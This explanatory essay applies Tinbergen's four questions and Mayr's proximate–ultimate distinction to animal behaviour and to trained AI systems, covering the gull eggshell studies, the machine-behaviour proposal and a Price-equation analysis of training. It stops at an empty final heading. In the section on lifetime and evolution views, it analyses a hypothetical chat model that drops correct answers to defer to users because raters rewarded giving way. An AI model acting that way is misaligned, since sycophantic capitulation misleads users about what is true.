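# Tinbergen's four questions and the proximate–ultimate distinction applied to trained AI systems

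## The four questions biologists ask about behaviour

Tinbergen's four questions are a scheme that biologists use to explain behaviour. They ask what produces the behaviour at that moment, how the individual animal came to be able to do it, what good it does, and how it arose among the animal's ancestors. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist who helped found the scientific study of animal behaviour, set the questions out in *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963). Two years earlier, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had made a coarser distinction between "proximate" causes, which act within the life of one individual, and "ultimate" causes, which lie in the evolution of its kind. Biologists now usually teach the two schemes together. Both men were thinking of living things, but in 2019 a group of researchers proposed asking the same four questions about AI systems.

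### Tinbergen's list and the two-by-two table

In his paper, Tinbergen tried to say what sort of science ethology is, and he defined it as the biological study of behaviour. Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) explain that by "biological" he meant the general scientific method together with a particular set of questions. Three of these, causation, survival value and evolution, came from the zoologist Julian Huxley, who, according to Taborsky (2014), had called them the three major problems of biology. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual, which gave learning a place of its own. Huxley's list didn't obviously cover a bird picking up its song in its first year, because that is part of the bird's own history rather than its species' history.

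Most biologists now say "mechanism" instead of Tinbergen's "causation", meaning the parts of the animal, and the interactions between them, that currently produce the behaviour. Ontogeny, or development, is how the individual came to have that mechanism. Others write "function" instead of Tinbergen's "survival value", meaning what a trait does that explains why it persisted or spread (philosophers have rival theories of what makes something a function). Tinbergen's "evolution" means evolutionary history, the sequence of ancestors and changes through which the present individual came to have the trait.

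Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges the four questions in a table. The rows separate explanations about a single individual from evolutionary ones. The columns separate explanations that trace a sequence of changes from those that deal with the trait in its current form.

| | A sequence of changes | The trait as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | Development: how does the trait arise in an individual? | Mechanism: how is the trait built, and how does it work? |
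| Evolutionary | Evolutionary history: through which ancestors and changes did the trait come down? | Function: how have variations in the trait affected fitness? |

Fitness here means success in leaving offspring. The table is useful, but function fits poorly in the "static" column because it involves some history. Nesse rightly words the function question in the past tense, since an effect can explain why a trait spread only if it occurred before the trait spread. Tinbergen might not have minded the poor fit, since he called his classification pragmatic rather than logical, as Taborsky points out. Taborsky thinks that much of the authority biologists later gave to the four questions rests on a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's paper. It is safer to treat the table as a checklist than as proof that explanations come in exactly four kinds.

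### Mayr's warbler

Mayr made his distinction in a 1961 article, *Cause and Effect in Biology*, using the example of a warbler at his house in New Hampshire that began its migration south on the night of 25 August. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, analyses Mayr's explanation of why it left. A biologist can ask how the migration works, and the answer gives its proximate causes: what triggers the flight, what keeps it going and what ends it. A biologist can also ask why the warbler migrates at all. Mayr answered that its ancestors showed the same heritable behaviour and reproduced successfully.

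That reply appeals to selection, the change that occurs in a population because variants that differ in a heritable trait leave different numbers of copies. It does not require the warbler to have the goal of reaching food or leaving offspring. The bird carries what Mayr called a genetic program, which exists because of what happened to earlier birds. Woodford argues that Mayr turned the "why" question into a second "how" question, about causes in the bird's ancestry instead of in the bird. Woodford reads Tinbergen as leaving more room for purpose. Tinbergen treated the function of a behaviour as something real that needs explaining, though he too explained it only by effects on survival and reproduction.

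Mayr's terminology has confused many readers. He called the study of proximate mechanisms "functional biology", as Nesse notes, although a trait's function, in the sense of what it is good for, is an evolutionary question.

### Why black-headed gulls carry off eggshells

Eggshell removal by black-headed gulls is a well-studied habit that shows what answers to all four questions look like. These gulls nest on the ground in colonies. Usually within a couple of hours of a chick's hatching, a parent picks up the empty shell, flies off with it and drops it at a distance. According to Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, this leaves the brood exposed for up to ten seconds, which is long enough for a winged predator to take a chick. Gulls also remove all sorts of strange objects from the nest, from well before the first egg until about a week after hatching.

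*Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* (Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues, 1962) reports a study of the habit at a large colony in the sand dunes near Ravenglass, in north-west England. Tinbergen also filmed the work, and the captions of the University of Oxford's *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull, Colour Silent Print, Tinbergen* give the counts.

They started with function. They hypothesised that the shell's bright white lining reveals the brood to predators that hunt by sight. This assumes that the brood is otherwise camouflaged, so they tested the camouflage first. They laid out 82 naturally coloured eggs and 82 white ones in the dunes and watched. Carrion crows, herring gulls and black-headed gulls took 14 of the natural eggs (17 per cent) and 41 of the white ones (50 per cent).

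In the next test all the eggs had their natural colour, but half lay about 10 cm from an empty shell. The experimenters hid all the eggs under a few straws, and hid the ones with shells slightly better, which should have worked against their hypothesis. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell nearby and 13 of those without. When the team varied the distance, predators took 63 eggs with the shell at 15 cm, 48 at 100 cm and 32 at 200 cm. *Eggshell Removal in Shorebirds* (Molly and Jennifer, 2006), a student course page from Reed College, gives the same result as 42, 32 and 21 per cent, which implies about 150 eggs at each distance.

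These effects are large, and the hypothesis predicts the decline with distance. But the tests measured only how much a shell endangers an unattended egg in a dune. They did not track the broods of parents that leave their shells lying, and they could not measure selection among the gulls' ancestors. The claim that gulls carry off shells because shells attracted crows to earlier nests is therefore an inference from the finding that shells attract crows.

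The case for camouflage is stronger if the other explanations are weak. Tinbergen had considered four other reasons to remove shells: a shell might cut the chicks, slip over an unhatched egg and trap it, obstruct brooding, or harbour bacteria. Molly and Jennifer describe two later studies that bear on these. Todd Arnold capped half of a set of American coot eggs with shells and found no significant difference in hatching, though others have found slight effects. Tex Sordahl put shells at various distances from mountain plover nests, and the parents carried away even those outside the nest if they were within 3 metres. A shell two metres away can hardly cut a chick or obstruct brooding. Camouflage does not explain every case, however. Some birds that nest in holes, where no crow could see a shell, also remove their shells, and the benefit may be hygiene.

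To study the mechanism, the researchers offered the gulls dummy eggshells. The gulls removed white dummies and khaki ones, which matched the ground colour of the egg, most often and green ones very rarely. Shape also mattered, as they removed real shells more often than cylindrical rings of the same colour, and rings more often than bent angles. A thin broken edge prompts removal, but a heavy object inside stops it, which keeps a parent from throwing away a chick that is halfway out of its egg. When the experimenters put a piece of lead as heavy as a chick into a shell, gulls nibbled at the shell but never removed it. When given an egg that had been blown empty but still had a whole shell, the gulls rolled it back into the nest like any other egg. One gull that got a blown egg with an extra rim of shell attached wavered between rolling it in and carrying it off.

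The evidence on development is thinner. First-time breeders remove shells that an experimenter puts in their nests before they have laid any eggs, so the habit does not depend on practice with hatching chicks. Experience does adjust it. In a pilot test, gulls that had incubated black eggs responded better to black dummies than other gulls did. Stanford University says the untaught part is "presumably" genetic. That caution is needed because a gull that has never bred has still lived long enough to learn other things.

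That leaves evolutionary history, which biologists reconstruct here by comparing related species. Most members of the gull and tern family remove their eggshells; *Eggshell Removal By Laughing Gulls* lists kittiwakes, Sandwich terns and royal terns as exceptions. Kittiwakes nest on narrow cliff ledges that predators have trouble reaching. Molly and Jennifer report the simplest account, which is that the ancestors of kittiwakes had the habit and kittiwakes lost it after they moved to the cliffs. This account is inferred from which living species have the habit, because nobody has observed the loss directly.

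Black-headed gulls also remove their eggshells much later than ringed plovers and oystercatchers, which nest alone. Tinbergen and colleagues traced the delay to other gulls in the colony, which eat newly hatched chicks while they are wet. A dry chick is much safer, so a parent that waits reduces the danger from neighbouring gulls, at some extra risk from crows.

### Why the four answers do not compete

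Two observers who see a gull carry an eggshell away from its nest might explain the behaviour differently. One might say that the gull found a light object with a thin white edge in its nest, and the other that eggshells attract crows. Both explanations can be right, even if the observers think they disagree, and no further fact about edges would count against the claim about crows.

Explanations truly compete only when they answer the same question. Camouflage and hygiene are rival accounts of the function, while colour and shape are candidate cues in the mechanism, where one or both may contribute. Anyone judging an explanation should therefore establish early which question it answers, because until then it is unclear what evidence could count against it.

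The answers do help to test one another, though. Gulls remove many kinds of conspicuous objects but mostly leave green ones alone. This finding about mechanism supports camouflage over hygiene as the function, since a green shell would carry as many bacteria as a white one. The different answers also support different predictions. Nobody would predict from the function that a bit of lead can stop a gull from removing a shell, and someone who knew only about edges and weights would have no reason to expect cliff-nesting gulls to leave their shells where they fall.

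Nesse makes the same case from medicine. A full account of fever covers how the body detects the relevant cues and raises its temperature, how those mechanisms develop, what advantage fever gave, and how the capacity evolved. Doctors who have all four answers can better explain why a trait is liable to go wrong.

### What "ultimate" has come to mean

Few biologists object to any of that. The disagreement is over Mayr's term "ultimate" and whether development belongs only on the proximate side of his distinction.

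The evolutionary biologist David Haig thinks that people who argue about proximate and ultimate causes often misunderstand each other because they conflate two distinctions (Okasha, 2020, *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*). The first is between immediate causes, such as the state of the warbler's body on 25 August, and historical causes, such as events in the lives of its distant ancestors. The second is between mechanism, or how the migration works, and function, or what it is for. Asking how a behaviour came about is different from asking what it is for, and the answer to the first question need not involve natural selection.

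Genetic drift is the standard case of a trait having an evolutionary history but no function. When variants make no difference to survival or reproduction, one of them can still become universal in a population by luck. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, note that even defenders of the term "ultimate cause" disagree about whether it covers drift. Dickins and Barton let traits that spread by drift count as having ultimate explanations, and Gardner calls that incorrect. A trait can also become useful for the first time when its environment changes, and this new use cannot explain how the trait evolved.

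Scholars disagree about what Mayr meant by "ultimate cause". Haig argues that he meant historical causes and that his followers misread him as talking about function, and Okasha finds the case persuasive. Laland and colleagues think he meant both, and they can quote him in support of each reading. They add that a function is not strictly a cause. Birds fly south because past selection favoured those that respond to the right cues; the better feeding grounds they have yet to reach cannot cause them to set out. Haig would retire the word "ultimate", partly because it makes evolutionary explanations sound grander than "merely proximate" ones, and Laland and colleagues agree. Mayr also came to recommend "evolutionary" instead.

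The critics seem right on this point. When a single word covers both function and evolutionary history, people are more likely to offer evidence for one as though it established the other.

### Individuals that shape their own selection

The second complaint is more substantive. Mayr treated whatever happens in an individual's lifetime as proximate and therefore, Laland and colleagues argue, as irrelevant to evolutionary explanation. Their counterexample is the peahen, whose preference for certain plumage is a proximate cause of her choice of mate. Her preference is also a source of selection on peacocks, because males with the plumage she prefers leave more offspring, and this shapes the plumage of later generations. Laland and colleagues call such two-way influence reciprocal causation, and they think it is far more common than biologists realised in 1961.

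They make a related point about development with sticklebacks, small fish that colonised lakes left by the glaciers. Separate populations repeatedly and quickly lost the pelvic girdle, because an important regulatory gene mutates unusually often and a single mutation produces the useful form. Selection favoured the fish without the girdle, but an account that mentions only selection leaves out that the way sticklebacks develop had made this variant likely to arise repeatedly.

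Defenders of Mayr's distinction reply that the feedback presupposes it. According to Laland and colleagues, Dickins and Barton hold that nobody can describe these cases without "proximate" and "ultimate" or synonyms for them. The peahen example partly supports them, because we can say that her preference plays two roles only if we can tell those roles apart. Gardner worries about a "tangled mess of causation" in which no explanation ever ends.

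Laland and colleagues concede that the old terms can describe the peahen, and they insist on keeping mechanism, function and evolutionary history distinct. They object to the word "ultimate" and to the rule that development belongs only on the proximate side. They say biologists already use coupled equations to handle causes that run in both directions. In a model of sexual selection, for example, one equation can give the change in plumage for a given preference and another the change in preference for a given plumage, and the modeller solves the two together.

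Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, tries to settle the matter with a case from economics. Strong reciprocity is people's willingness to punish those who break a norm or reward those who keep it, even at a personal loss. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players could contribute to a common pot or free-ride, and could also pay to punish free-riders. About 84 per cent of them paid to punish at least once, and contributions rose over the rounds, whereas they normally fall without punishment. Critics objected that a taste for punishment is a proximate cause and doesn't explain why evolution would have produced people who have it. Laland and colleagues replied that social norms can create selection for such tastes.

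Vromen thinks both camps misdescribe the research. Researchers who study strong reciprocity use brain imaging to find out what motivates punishers, and separate evolutionary models to find out how such a motive could have spread. The feedback in those models is sequential. Norms at one time affect who has offspring, which changes the psychology of later generations, who may then change the norms. So Vromen would keep "proximate" and "ultimate" as names for kinds of explanation and use other words for kinds of cause.

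Applying the terms "proximate" and "ultimate" to explanations rather than events resolves most of the dispute. A peahen's choice of mate, for example, belongs in a proximate explanation of her mating and in an ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail, and which one applies depends on what the biologist wants to explain. A proximate explanation covers mechanism and development, and an ultimate explanation covers function and evolutionary history. Each of these needs its own evidence. One substantive criticism remains, which is that biologists cannot assume in advance that the way individuals develop has had no effect on how their lineage changed.

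### How a neural network is trained

Applying the four questions to an AI system also requires a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how much each intermediate result counts towards the next, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers design the network's layout, or architecture, but they do not write the weights by hand; the weights typically start out random, and training changes them. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The usual method is gradient descent. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect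 the error, and then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces it. It repeats this a very large number of times. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment, so that they can run and compare them later. Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first is pretraining on a large body of text, and the second is post-training, which further adjusts the same weights to make the model follow instructions or earn rewards, for example for answers that human raters prefer.

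## What the machine-behaviour proposal asks researchers to do

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, a review in *Nature*, argue that scientists should study intelligent machines much as ethologists study animals, by observing what the machines do in the places where people use them. The 23 researchers came from fields ranging from robotics and economics to evolutionary biology. Iyad Rahwan, the lead author and a computational social scientist, traces the idea to his friendship with Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour (*The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, interview in Quanta Magazine, August 2019). Rahwan had wondered why Couzin wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists were studying algorithms.

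### Why watch machines at all

Part of the case for studying machine behaviour is that algorithms already rank news, score borrowers, set prices, direct police patrols and inform parole decisions. A system's behaviour is also hard to predict from its design. The code that sets up and trains a network can be short, yet even the people who wrote it may struggle to explain the trained network's outputs. Companies often keep code and training data secret, so outsiders may see only a system's inputs and outputs. Even the full code might not be enough, because behaviour also depends on the people and other systems that a machine interacts with. Small effects can also add up. Misinformation may do little harm if it reaches a few people, but a lot if it spreads across a social network.

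Rahwan and colleagues think engineers mostly test whether a system does its job, for instance whether a classifier is accurate or a game-playing program wins. Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine an invented example of what such tests could miss, in which self-driving cars have eliminated 90 per cent of fatal accidents, but one maker's cars kill far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. Those cars might pass every benchmark, and nobody would see the pattern without comparing how different makers' cars behave on the road. To find such patterns, the group want researchers to use methods from the behavioural sciences, such as randomised experiments, causal inference from observational data and statistics on whole populations of machines.

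Some machines are not worth studying in this way. Rahwan says a washing machine has "uninteresting behavior", because engineers can predict nearly everything it does, including most of its malfunctions. A very simple program that reposts other people's messages is worth studying, because no one can tell from its few rules what will happen once people and other programs respond to it.

### The adapted table

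Rahwan and colleagues keep the two-by-two layout of Tinbergen's questions and rewrite each box for machines.

| | A sequence of changes | The behaviour as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | Development: how does a type of machine acquire the behaviour, through engineering, training or experience? | Mechanism: what is the behaviour, what triggers it and how does the machine produce it? |
| Ultimate | Evolution: which incentives and market forces made the behaviour evolve and spread, and within what limits? | Function: which consequences of the behaviour make it persist, such as its appeal to users or companies? |

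In the machine-behaviour proposal, the mechanism of a behaviour is whatever triggers and generates it in a particular setting. Simple rules for buying and selling explain the trades of early trading programs. A poker program's play might depend on how it represents the state of the game. A driverless car's overtaking depends on the algorithms that produce its driving policy, how well its perception system detects and classifies objects, and how accurately the car steers.

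A machine's behaviour can develop in several ways. Programmers shape it through design choices, such as the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step moves the weights) or the architecture of an image-recognition network. They also choose the dataset, and a classifier's behaviour depends heavily on which features its examples represent. Engineers can later change a machine already in use with a software update. A machine can also learn from its own experience. For example, a trading program that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term profit may pick up peculiar short-term strategies from how the market responded to its earlier trades.

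For function, the group look at consequences that make machines more or less common. A successful trading strategy can spread when its developers change employers or when rivals reverse-engineer it. Commercial pressure can also preserve behaviour with bad side effects. A social media site that maximises engagement may create filter bubbles, in which users see mostly what suits their existing views, but a site that does not maximise engagement may go out of business. Without regulation, a self-driving car that does not put its own passengers first may sell poorly. Some behaviour exists to cope with other machines. Attackers design inputs that fool a system, its developers respond, and the result may resemble predator–prey dynamics.

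Evolutionary history explains features that present use does not. The group gives the example of the human hand, which owes its internal structure to its descent from the fin of a bony fish. They say machines also show path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. Decisions about microprocessor design still influence computing, and established traditions such as neural networks make some new algorithms easier to reach than others. A program may attend to certain features only because they mattered in an early successful application. Developers spread traits faster by openly sharing code and training data, as driverless-car companies may do with object-detection software. An update can carry a single improvement in one car's behaviour to millions of cars at once.

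### What the group concede

Rahwan and colleagues admit that none of this works quite like evolution in animals. Most animals inherit from two parents in one event, whereas algorithms inherit much more flexibly and have "a designer with an objective in the background". Institutions also intervene, as when a patent stops a rival from copying a behaviour or privacy law stops a system from using certain information.

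Rahwan and colleagues also warn against treating machines too much like people or animals, since machine intelligence may be qualitatively different and even alien. They point out that one difference helps researchers, who can dissect and modify an AI system more thoroughly than they can most living things.

The paper seems to give too little attention to the designer. Nobody intended gulls to carry off eggshells, so only the past effects of the habit can explain why it spread. But a developer can install a behaviour because she expects it to be useful, before it has had any effect. Her expectation is then part of the explanation, and there may be no history of successful copying.

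### Where the filing strains

The proposal places design choices in two categories. The wiring of a network counts as development, while the tradition of building neural networks counts as evolution. Software updates are likewise treated both as changes to a machine after deployment and as "mutations" that spread through a fleet. This overlap is acceptable if the categories classify explanations rather than events, as with the peahen's choice of mate. An update helps to explain both how one car came to drive as it does and how a driving style became common. But when a manufacturer sends the same update to every car, the update does not spread through competition among the cars. Selection, if there is any, happens earlier, when engineers choose among candidate versions, or later, when buyers choose among manufacturers.

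"Function" is harder to interpret because the proposal uses it in two senses. In the text, a behaviour has a function if it is useful now to particular people, whereas in the table, its function lies in the consequences that make it persist. The two often coincide, but a useful behaviour can disappear when the system's maker goes bankrupt, and a useless one can spread because it came with a popular piece of shared code. The distinction matters for explaining filter bubbles. If sites keep their ranking systems because engagement brings in money, engagement explains why the systems persist, and the bubbles may be only a by-product.

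The proposal also puts incentives and market forces in two places, discussing them under function in the text but using them to define evolution in the table. This blurs the distinction that critics of the word "ultimate" had wanted biologists to keep, between what a behaviour is for and which ancestors it came through. A researcher who uses the table would do better to put incentives under function and reserve evolutionary history for the sequence of earlier machines.

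Driverless cars appear in all four boxes, but the behaviour is not the same each time. The mechanism example is overtaking, the function example is putting passengers first, and the evolution example is shared software for detecting objects and planning paths. The group never apply all four questions to a single machine behaviour, as Tinbergen and his colleagues did with eggshell removal. Answering all four about overtaking would mean finding out what the car detects just before it pulls out, which training data and design choices gave it that response, whether its style of overtaking affected sales or the engineers' choice between versions, and which earlier driving software it came from. The paper proposes a research programme, and its examples illustrate the boxes without testing whether the sorting leads to better explanations.

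The examples also predate today's large language models. Most of the machines in them have one main job, such as trading or driving, which makes it fairly easy to say whom the behaviour serves. A language model drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions with the same weights, so researchers have to ask about the function of a particular behaviour, because "the function of the machine" is too vague. The list of developmental routes also omits the now usual sequence of pretraining and post-training, though both would fit under training.

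### One machine, many machines, machines with people

Researchers can ask each of the four questions at three scales. At the smallest scale, they study individual machines. They might compare how one machine behaves under different conditions, for example by testing a recidivism-prediction program on data very unlike its training data. They might also compare several machines under the same conditions, for example by submitting identical advertising inputs to different platforms.

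The next scale is the collective, since some patterns exist only in groups of machines. The proposal's main example is financial trading, where programs react to each other faster than any person can. It describes flash crashes, or sudden collapses in price, as clearly unintended results of these interactions. A researcher who understood one trading program completely could still fail to find the cause of a crash by looking inside it.

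The largest scale includes people as well as machines. In laboratory experiments cited in the proposal, simple bots improved coordination among people, and other bots cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Rahwan and colleagues think researchers know too little about feedback outside the laboratory, where people use an algorithm's output to make decisions and those decisions then become training data for the same algorithm. This feedback resembles the reciprocal causation that some biologists describe, and researchers who studied only the machine or only its users would miss half of it.

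Researchers who set up fake personas to study a platform may breach its terms of service, and in 2019 it was unclear whether that could lead to civil or criminal penalties. Experiments on live systems can also harm ordinary users.

### Objections to the programme

Rahwan relays an objection from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who opposes attributing agency to machines because she thinks it takes responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving. He replies that "behaviour" implies no free will, since biologists study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. The paper similarly argues that it is useful to study how dogs behave, even though the owner is responsible when a dog bites a passer-by. Rahwan is not entirely consistent, as he also says in the interview that machines increasingly "have agency".

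The reply deals with the word but not with all of Bryson's worry. An explanation such as "the market selected for engagement" can leave out the managers who decided to maximise engagement and could have decided otherwise. An account of selection among gulls has no such people to leave out. Evolutionary explanations of machines should therefore name the people who made the choices, where they are known.

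The group also expect critics to say that talk of agents distracts from training data. They answer that no behaviour can be fully separated from the environment in which it developed, and that researchers should find out how a machine's behaviour varies across environments. This is reasonable, although outsiders cannot vary training data that a company keeps secret. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that the group had "labeled" a field more than invented one, partly so that other scientists would take the work seriously.

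### Who has taken it up

Rahwan went on to direct the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. *Concept 1*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement of the centre's research, gives machine behaviour as the main focus and includes an adapted version of the table. Most of the topics it lists, such as cooperation between humans and machines and the effect of AI on human culture, belong to the largest of the three scales. Josh Bongard, a co-author of the proposal, took the idea back to biology in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (Bongard and Levin, 2021), which uses the "science of machine behavior" to update the old comparison of organisms with machines.

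An attempt to apply ethology to language models made less progress. *Large Language Model Ethology*, a series of posts begun in 2023, presented the approach as an agenda for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its author wanted to offer a fresh perspective more than rigorous foundations. Dissatisfied with most of the drafts, the author left 80 per cent of the series unposted but promised more.

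Recent authors often borrow the observational approach without organising their work around the four questions. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers left 13 AI agents, all called Eko, on a simulated island for 30 hours each without a specific objective. They replayed the runs and compiled an ethogram, a catalogue of a species' behaviours, citing Tinbergen for this way of approaching an unfamiliar animal. Eko also writes out its reasoning in English, a source of evidence Tinbergen lacked. The researchers count that text as part of the behaviour, which avoids assuming that it reports the real causes.

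*Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, mentions the four questions in a short history of ethology. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, uses the 2019 proposal to introduce the study of language-model behaviour, and presents that study as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) covers single agents, groups of agents, and agents interacting with people, a division similar to the scales in the 2019 proposal. For adaptation, however, it uses the Fogg Behavior Model, which explains an action by motivation, ability and a prompt.

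*AI Agent Behavioral Science* also contrasts a "behavioral perspective" with one that explains models by their internal workings. The 2019 table has no such division, since mechanism is one of its four boxes. But Rahwan encouraged the division when he told Quanta Magazine that the observable characteristics of machines matter most. Watching a machine is a good way to discover what needs explaining, but observation alone will not answer all four questions.

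He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use Tinbergen's questions more directly. Their paper on interpretability relies mainly on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. They add Tinbergen's questions as a further guide. They note that mechanism is already the standard concern of mechanistic interpretability. They place datasets, training methods and architecture under development, along with changes during a model's "lifetime" such as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Under evolution, they ask which incentives shaped the dominant models, so they mix incentives with ancestry, as the 2019 table does.

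The proposal also notes that a network has little innate behaviour, so its "natural" behaviour is harder to define than an animal's usually is. It suggests analysing how deployed models respond to users' actual requests, for example to find out which kinds of false statement users encounter most often. This would be closer to field observation than scoring models on a hand-picked test.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third meaning of "function", in which a system's training objective defines its function. The paper likens this kind of analysis to the way biologists understand organisms through evolutionary pressures. But a model's success in predicting the next token does not explain why a company kept that model and discarded another. The comparison also gives the training objective a role like that of the pressures that shaped a species, whereas the machine-behaviour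 proposal treats training as part of an individual's development.

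## Deciding whether training is a lifetime or an evolution

An explanation cannot treat training as both an individual's development and the counterpart of evolution. The choice comes before the four questions, because which facts are proximate depends on what we count as the individual and when we say its life begins.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

On what can be called the lifetime view, the individual is a neural network, whose life runs from its random starting weights through pretraining and post-training until its maker withdraws it. On this view, training is the network's development, and evolution happens outside the network, among the companies that build models, keep some, drop others and copy what works. Rahwan and colleagues classify training and evolution this way, and Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise assigns AI companies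 the role of evolution.

On the evolution view, each update of the weights during training is something like a generation, and the finished weights are like an animal's genome, which the individual starts with and cannot change. Each conversation is then a separate individual, which learns from whatever is in the prompt and ends with the chat. One reason to see a conversation this way is that learning from the prompt, called in-context learning, is normally the only kind left once a model is in use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes in-context learning as an inner loop within the outer loop of pretraining.

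Other researchers use some of the vocabulary without adopting the whole scheme. Naomi Saphra recommends an evolutionary view of training. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman and colleagues use "ultimate cause" for the way training produced a structure in a network.

Suppose a chat model apologises and changes its answer whenever a user objects, even when the answer was right. It picked up this habit in reward training, after pretraining, because the people rating its answers preferred ones that gave in to the user. On the lifetime view, this is a fact about development, so it is proximate. It leaves the question of function open because it does not show whether the habit made the company more likely to keep this model or users more likely to stay. On the evolution view, the same fact is about selection, so it is ultimate. It then seems to answer the question of function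 as well, with the answer that the model apologises because apologies earned reward.

| Fact about the apologising model | Lifetime view | Evolution view |
|---|---|---|
| The user's objection triggers the apology | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Earlier messages in the chat made it more deferential | Late development | Development |
| Raters rewarded answers that gave way | Development | Function and evolutionary history |
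| Pretraining text contained many apologies | Development | Evolutionary history |
| The company kept this model and dropped a blunter one | Function | Selection between whole lineages |

The columns differ only in their labels, but the labels affect what an investigator does next. Someone who holds the lifetime view will compare checkpoints from before and after reward training, then still want to know why the company kept the result. Someone who holds the evolution view may stop at the raters, believing the ultimate explanation is complete. Two people who agree on every fact about the model can still argue over whether the reward training was a proximate cause.

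### Lewontin's conditions

The choice is partly one of convenience, but the evolution view also makes a factual claim, that training works by something like natural selection. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Members of a population must differ (variation), their offspring must resemble them in those differences (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differences in reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or even living things, so neural networks could in principle meet them.

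An ordinary training run meets only one of the three conditions for natural selection, which are heredity, variation and differences in reproduction. Heredity is very strong, because each new set of weights is the old set with small changes. But only one set of weights exists at a time, so the population has no variation between members. Each set also has exactly one successor, so reproduction doesn't differ either. When a network predicts badly, gradient descent corrects it instead of replacing it with a better network.

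*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), by the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, is the fullest recent defence of the evolution view. Some researchers argue that because language models learn grammar without any inborn grammar, children could too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that training belongs with evolution, not learning. They distinguish maturation, in which an inborn faculty unfolds when a child hears speech; learning, which builds up gradually and depends entirely on exposure; and evolution, which they define as blind variation and environmental selection over populations across generations. If training is evolution in this sense, they argue, a model's success shows nothing about whether children learn their language or mature into it.

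In their account, the population is the space of possible weight settings, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and the need to predict text is the selection pressure. They compare post-training on human ratings to sexual selection. A model "survives" if it predicts well and otherwise "dies", though they say these words are metaphors.

The account fails by their own definition. A population consists of members that exist and reproduce, and merely possible weight settings do neither. Gradient descent is also not blind, because the computer calculates each change from the error. Their definition of learning, a gradual process that depends on exposure, fits training much better. They also call the architecture a "digital genome", but the architecture normally stays the same throughout a run. If the architecture is the genome, training happens to an individual that already has one.

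They also appeal to scale. They say that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT, and that models go through more generations of selection than the whole history of life. The second claim is far off. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, or roughly 100,000 updates. A line of bacteria dividing once a day for three billion years would go through about a trillion generations. In any case, the length of training doesn't make it evolution rather than learning within a lifetime.

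Their essay offers a test. If a trained model has acquired something like an inborn grammar, it should learn a new human language from little data and struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share. The test is worth trying, but it cannot decide between the two views, because a network that had spent its "lifetime" on human languages would also find another one easier than an unnatural one. Their point about children doesn't depend on evolution either. A model is trained on far more words than any child hears, and its architecture favours some solutions over others. Either fact would weaken the inference from models to children on its own.

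### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, makes the missing population easier to see. It divides any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

mean(w) · Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

- z is the value of some trait in one member of the population, and mean(z) is its average over all members.
- w is the member's fitness, meaning the number of successors it leaves, and mean(w) is the average number.
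- Δmean(z) is the average trait among the successors minus the average among the present members.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors.
- Δz, for one member, is the average trait of its successors minus its own.
- E(w · Δz) is the average of w times Δz over the present members. Biologists call it the transmission term.

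Suppose a company trains four candidate models, which wrongly give way to users in 10, 12, 14 and 20 per cent of test conversations, an average of 14. The company keeps only the best and trains it further, which lowers its rate to 7. One candidate has one successor and the rest have none, so the mean number of successors, mean(w), is ¼. The covariance is 10/4 − ¼ · 14 = −1, and the transmission term is ¼ · (−3) = −0.75. Dividing both by mean(w) gives −4 and −3. Of the seven-point fall from 14 to 7, four points therefore came from the company's choice between models and three from training the one it chose.

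In the Price equation, a single training run is a population of one member with one successor, so its fitness w is 1. The covariance between fitness and any trait is zero in a population of one, so the selection term is zero. The equation reduces to Δmean(z) = Δz, and all the change, however large or useful, is in the transmission term.

This result is a matter of accounting, and it depends on what someone chooses to count as a member. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the same point about the Price equation in general, calling it a notational description of change that assumes nothing about how the change comes about. (He scales fitness so that its mean is 1, and the factor on the left disappears.) The zero therefore shows that there is no selection among whole networks within a run, but it does not rule out selection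 among smaller things.

### Populations inside a run

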